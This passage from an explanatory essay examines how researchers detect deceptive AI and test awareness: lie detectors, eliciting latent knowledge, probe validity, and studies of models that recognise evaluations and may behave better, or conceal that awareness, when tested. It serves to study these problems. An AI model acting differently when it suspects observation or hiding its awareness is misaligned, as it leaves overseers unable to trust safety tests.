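The last workaround is to train detectors on simple deception and hope they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, and Luikham's results give this some support. But a developer considering withdrawing a model because of a detector's score needs evidence that the detector works on strategic deception, and getting that evidence still requires labelled examples of it.

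Games could provide some evidence without labels for individual lies. Smith and colleagues suggest having equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and giving a lie detector to only one of them. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. But it might be detecting something other than lies. In the game Werewolf, players with one role have to lie, so a detector could help just by recognising that role.

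### Knowledge that people cannot check

These difficulties are part of a more general problem called eliciting latent knowledge. If a system has information that we lack, we have no reliable way to recover it. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Paul Christiano and his research organisation ARC with identifying this problem.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues distinguishes two ways a system might answer questions. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

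Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a model that developers train to say whether computer programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose that the model knows the truth about every program. There are four cases:

| Program | What the model knows | What the engineer would think | Engineer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
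| Works and looks right | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious fault | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Has a subtle fault that the engineer misses | Faulty | Correct | Correct |
| Works but looks wrong to the engineer | Correct | Faulty | Faulty |

If the training data contain only programs like those in the top two rows, reporting what the model knows and reporting what the engineer would think both match the labels perfectly. Adding more programs of these kinds would not favour either one.

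Adding the other programs makes things worse if the engineer labels them, because training would then favour a model that predicts the engineer's opinion over one that reports what it knows. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 programs belong in the bottom two rows. The model that predicts the engineer's opinion agrees with all of the labels, while the one that reports what it knows agrees with 98 per cent of them.

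Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and a model can learn to predict them, every model that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The second result assumes that training doesn't favour any model over another that performs equally well, and it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is.

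The proofs concern training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so examining its activations might help. But if the activations encode both the truth about the program and the engineer's probable opinion, a probe trained on the engineer's labels could still learn to detect the opinion instead of the truth. The experiments with Alice showed that a search for a model's knowledge can find someone's opinion instead.

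A developer could plant subtle faults that the engineer will miss and label those programs correctly. A readout that matches these labels would not be tracking the engineer's opinion, but it could be tracking the opinion of whoever planted the faults. A readout of that person's opinion would differ from a readout of the model's knowledge only on programs the person misjudges, where the model's knowledge would be most useful.

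A lie detector trained on transcripts that people can label might similarly detect what a reader would call a lie. *Telling FIBS* provides evidence against this for its probes, which distinguished between two models that gave the same denial, even though a reader would have judged both denials alike. The researchers could run that test only because they knew which model had the goal.

The researcher with the missing file can set up a similar test. She can delete files so that the deletions appear in the model's tool output but not in the employee's log, and ask the model to deny them. If the score along d is high for these denials, it isn't merely tracking what the employee would conclude from the log. To rely on d for a deletion she can't check herself, she still has to assume that d works in that case too.

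## Weighing the evidence and stating the assumptions

If lies are rare, a lie may still be unlikely even when the score along d is high. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they infer what people are thinking from brain scans.

### Reverse inference

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes a common argument:

1. During a new task, a certain brain area was active.
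2. In earlier studies, that area was active when people used a certain mental process.
3. Therefore people use that process in the new task.

He calls this reverse inference because it goes from the brain activity back to the process. In one study, for example, an area associated with reward was more active in rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

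The argument isn't deductively valid unless the area is active only during that process. But the activity can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

P(state | sign) = P(sign | state) × P(state) / [P(sign | state) × P(state) + P(sign | no state) × P(no state)]

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, which many researchers associate with language. In a database of brain-imaging results, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8 per cent). Activity there is therefore about 2.3 times as likely when a task involves language. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a task involved language should raise that estimate to 69 per cent after seeing the area active. By a common convention, a ratio below 3, like this one, is weak evidence, and one above 10 is strong.

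A rare state can remain improbable even when a very strong sign of it appears. Suppose a state is present in 1 case in 1,000, and a sign appears in 95 per cent of cases with the state and 1 per cent of cases without it. The sign is then 95 times as likely when the state is present. In 100,000 cases, the sign appears in 95 of the 100 cases with the state and 999 of the 99,900 without it, so the state is present in only 8.7 per cent of the cases with the sign.

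Now add a second sign that appears in 80 per cent of cases with the state and 4 per cent of those without, which makes it 20 times as likely when the state is present. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

| Signs observed | Cases with the state | Cases without it | Probability of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sign | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| The first and an independent second | 76 | 40 | 66% |
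| The first and a second that only repeats it | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| The first and a second that shares half of its false alarms | 76 | 520 | 13% |

In the last row, half of the first sign's false alarms come from something that always sets off the second sign too, such as exam-like wording. This raises the second sign's overall false-alarm rate only from 4 to about 4.5 per cent, so testing each sign separately would hardly reveal the problem. The researcher has to check how often the second sign is also wrong in the cases where the first is wrong.

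She can also use a sign in cases where the state is more common. Poldrack recommends choosing tasks that are likely to involve the process in question. If she already knows from the log that the model deleted the file, and 1 in 10 denials in such cases is a lie, the first sign alone raises the probability of a lie to 91 per cent.

### Construct validity

These calculations require error rates, which researchers can measure only if they know when the state is present. Psychologists often have the same problem, because nothing they can observe settles how anxious or intelligent someone is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is meant to.

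Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. If the test measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern, including these weak correlations.

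This works only if a theory predicts which correlations to expect. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs. This network plays much the same role as the theory in Lewis's method of defining terms.

Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than it looks if both measure the same irrelevant thing. In another example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a creativity test correlate 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle. Squaring the correlation suggests that at least 36 per cent of the variation in the test scores reflects creativity. Cronbach and Meehl call this estimate tentative, because the test may overlap with a part of the puzzle that has nothing to do with creativity. If fast readers do better on both, the scores would correlate even if neither measured creativity. Agreement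 between methods therefore supports a claim only to the extent that the methods would fail for different reasons.

Disagreement between tests is also hard to interpret. If two tests of the same construct don't correlate as expected, the problem may be in either test or in the construct itself. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

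### Did the model know it was in a test?

Suppose a developer recreates the missing-file case as a safety test, with an invented company and employee, and the model admits that it deleted the file. This is reassuring only if the model would also admit it in real use. If it knew it was being tested, it may have behaved better than usual. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

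The developer knows that the situation was a test, but she still has to establish that the model represented it as one. If she wants to discount the result, she also has to establish that this representation changed the model's answer. Developers and researchers have looked for evidence in what models write, in their activations and in the effects of steering.

### Written remarks and silence

The simplest evidence is a remark in the model's reasoning, such as "this looks like a test". In Apollo's safety tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

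OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra write a new final turn for each, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which were real work, so such remarks sometimes appear when there is no test. But those conversations came from a mix of models, so 0.76 per cent isn't Astra's own false-alarm rate.

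A lack of remarks is much harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared two versions of Claude Opus. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report its results:

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an evaluation without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

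By itself, the first row would suggest that the newer model recognised fewer tests. The second row suggests that it could recognise more of them, but the question itself may have led the model to consider for the first time that it might be in a test.

Developers sometimes infer awareness that a model didn't express. In three families of extreme scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. In the system card, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic infers that the model was probably also aware of this in runs where it said nothing, because the scenarios were so similar. That inference is reasonable between runs that closely resemble each other.

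*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and suggests that Astra may be choosing not to mention its awareness. This is possible, but if aware models are more likely than unaware ones to make a remark, silence must lower the probability of awareness at least slightly. The post's reason is that Astra is more capable than its predecessor and uses fewer tokens, so the argument depends on how strongly those facts indicate hidden awareness.

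### Probe readings and steering

Activations might reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when its output doesn't mention it. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. But tests and real conversations also differ in wording, and the representations may reflect only that difference.

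For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared activations with remarks at each turn of its behavioural tests. The notes *Evaluation Awareness* give the results:

| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs but no remark | 6.5% |
| A remark but no clear internal signs | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model made a remark in 1.1 per cent of turns, and only about a quarter of those turns also had clear internal signs of awareness. If a remark is good evidence of awareness, the activation method missed most of the cases that anyone could check. If the activation method is right, the model made most of its remarks without being aware. The figures don't show which method is at fault, but they are evidence against treating the two as interchangeable.

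Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared all three kinds of evidence in open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's activations. The prompts in each pair gave the same task, but one described the other party as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. At the best layer, scores along this direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. They also used another model to check the six models' written responses for any hint of awareness, and it flagged at most 6.1 per cent.

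The probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead to a remark, with rank correlations below 0.19. This is partly because remarks were rare. When only 6.1 per cent of responses contain any hint, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of about 0.41. In the model with the fewest hints, where 0.17 per cent of responses contain one, the limit is about 0.07. But random directions have the same limits, and in four of the six models the probe did worse than the best random direction.

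When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models, pushing activations towards "AI evaluator" still raised the average awareness score in three of them, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. As with other steering results, this doesn't show that the models were already using the direction, because the push may only have made the topic of evaluation more prominent.

Steering can also test whether awareness changes behaviour. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic suppressed the representations it had linked to awareness and studied the effects. OpenAI used a simpler check when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding tasks. Astra took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions overall, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown awareness in its reasoning. Awareness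 that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but awareness they didn't express still could.

Each kind of evidence needs its own bridging assumption:

| Evidence | Bridging assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model mentions a test | It writes this because it takes the situation to be a test | It mentions tests out of habit, or only considers the possibility |
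| The model doesn't mention a test | It would have mentioned one if it had recognised it | Training has made such remarks less common |
| It identifies the test when asked | It had already done so before the question | The question prompted the idea |
| A probe gives a high reading | The reading tracks what the model takes its situation to be | The reading tracks exam-like wording |
| Steering changes remarks or behaviour | The edit changes how the model represents its situation | The edit changes the topic or something else |

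Exam-like wording can cause both a remark and a high probe reading, so the two may not be independent evidence. They are even less independent if the probe was trained on transcripts that contain such remarks. The developer would learn more by combining a probe reading with a test that holds the wording fixed, such as giving the model the same request with and without a reliable sign that the company is real.

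### A model trained to mark tests

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning while still adding the symbol.

How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers when they told the model only that it belonged to the invented family. This rose to 94.3 per cent when they added that the model was being evaluated, and fell to zero when they instead added that it wasn't.

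The researchers then used three kinds of method to predict the symbol from activations: linear probes, a tool that estimates which words an activation will promote, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None had access to the symbol's meaning. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions of these methods had median AUROCs of 0.661, 0.717 and 0.632 respectively, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken awareness.

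That conclusion assumes the symbol marks awareness. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions, and it tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test. But it was slightly less common where the original model had remarked on the intent behind a request. In one set of agent tasks, the symbol appeared in only 0.4 per cent of runs even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated.

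The symbol therefore seems to mark recognition of exam-style questions better than it marks suspicion in general. A probe for general suspicion could give different readings from the symbol and still be accurate. As Cronbach and Meehl would expect, the poor match could come from a problem with the probes, the symbol or the idea that evaluation awareness is a single state. The study still gives developers good reason not to treat a low probe reading as proof that a model didn't recognise a test.

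### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want researchers to set out such assumptions before others discover that they are false. They borrow the idea from economics, where people who disagree about a causal claim can at least see which assumptions it rests on. A paper that makes a causal claim about a model's internals should:

1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
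3. List the assumptions the strategy needs, with the reasons for believing them.
4. Test at least one of them, or state what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if they were false.

Lin and Liu distinguish validating a claim from identifying a mechanism. A validation measure is a measure of an observed effect, such as how much steering increased the model's remarks about tests. An identification assumption is what justifies attributing that effect to one mechanism rather than another. The measure can be high even when the assumption is false, as when a patch changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

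Lin and Liu audited ten papers, none of which had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three did so in part. The two that separated the measure from the assumptions were both studies of how such measures fail. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and only one person coded them, so the audit shows that the problem exists in well-known work but not how common it is.

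Their second audit covered only the abstracts and basic details of 30 further papers. The two coders agreed on only 57 per cent of the papers, even when judging just whether the abstract disclosed any assumptions.

One objection to the proposal is that authors would fill the new section with standard phrases. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should look for assumptions that matter and results that could refute them. A list of assumptions is useful only if it is specific to the claim.

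### The assumptions behind the evaluation claim

For the recreated missing-file test, the developer's causal claim might be "the model admitted the deletion partly because it took the situation to be a test". Her strategy is to lower its score along a direction for evaluation and see whether it still admits the deletion. Suppose it does so in 90 of 100 ordinary runs and in 50 of 100 runs with the lower score. An equally large change along a random direction leaves the number at 89. Following Lin and Liu, she could state her assumptions like this:

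| Assumption | What would count against it | What she could still conclude if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The direction tracks whether the model takes itself to be in a test | The score is just as high when a teacher asks the model to proofread an exam | Something that goes with tests, such as their wording, makes admissions more common |
| The edit changes nothing else that affects the answer | The edit also makes the model deny mistakes in conversations where its score was already low | The edit reduces admissions for an unknown reason |
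| The edit works through a pathway the model normally uses | Copying in whole activations from realistic conversations doesn't reduce admissions | The direction can control the answer but may not normally do so |
| The edit removes the model's suspicion completely | The model still writes that it may be in a test | Suspicion may account for more than 40 of the 90 admissions |

The random direction helps with the second assumption, because it shows that an arbitrary change of that size doesn't cause the same drop. It doesn't help with the first assumption, but the proofreading test does, because it keeps the exam-like wording while giving the model no reason to think that someone is testing it.

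If the proofreading request scores just as high, the developer has to give up her claim about what the model knew. She still shouldn't expect the model to admit 90 per cent of deletions in real use, because real conversations would lack the exam-like wording. She could rewrite the test to sound like ordinary work and run it again. If the first assumption is true, new wording may not be enough, because the model could recognise the test from something else, such as a made-up company.
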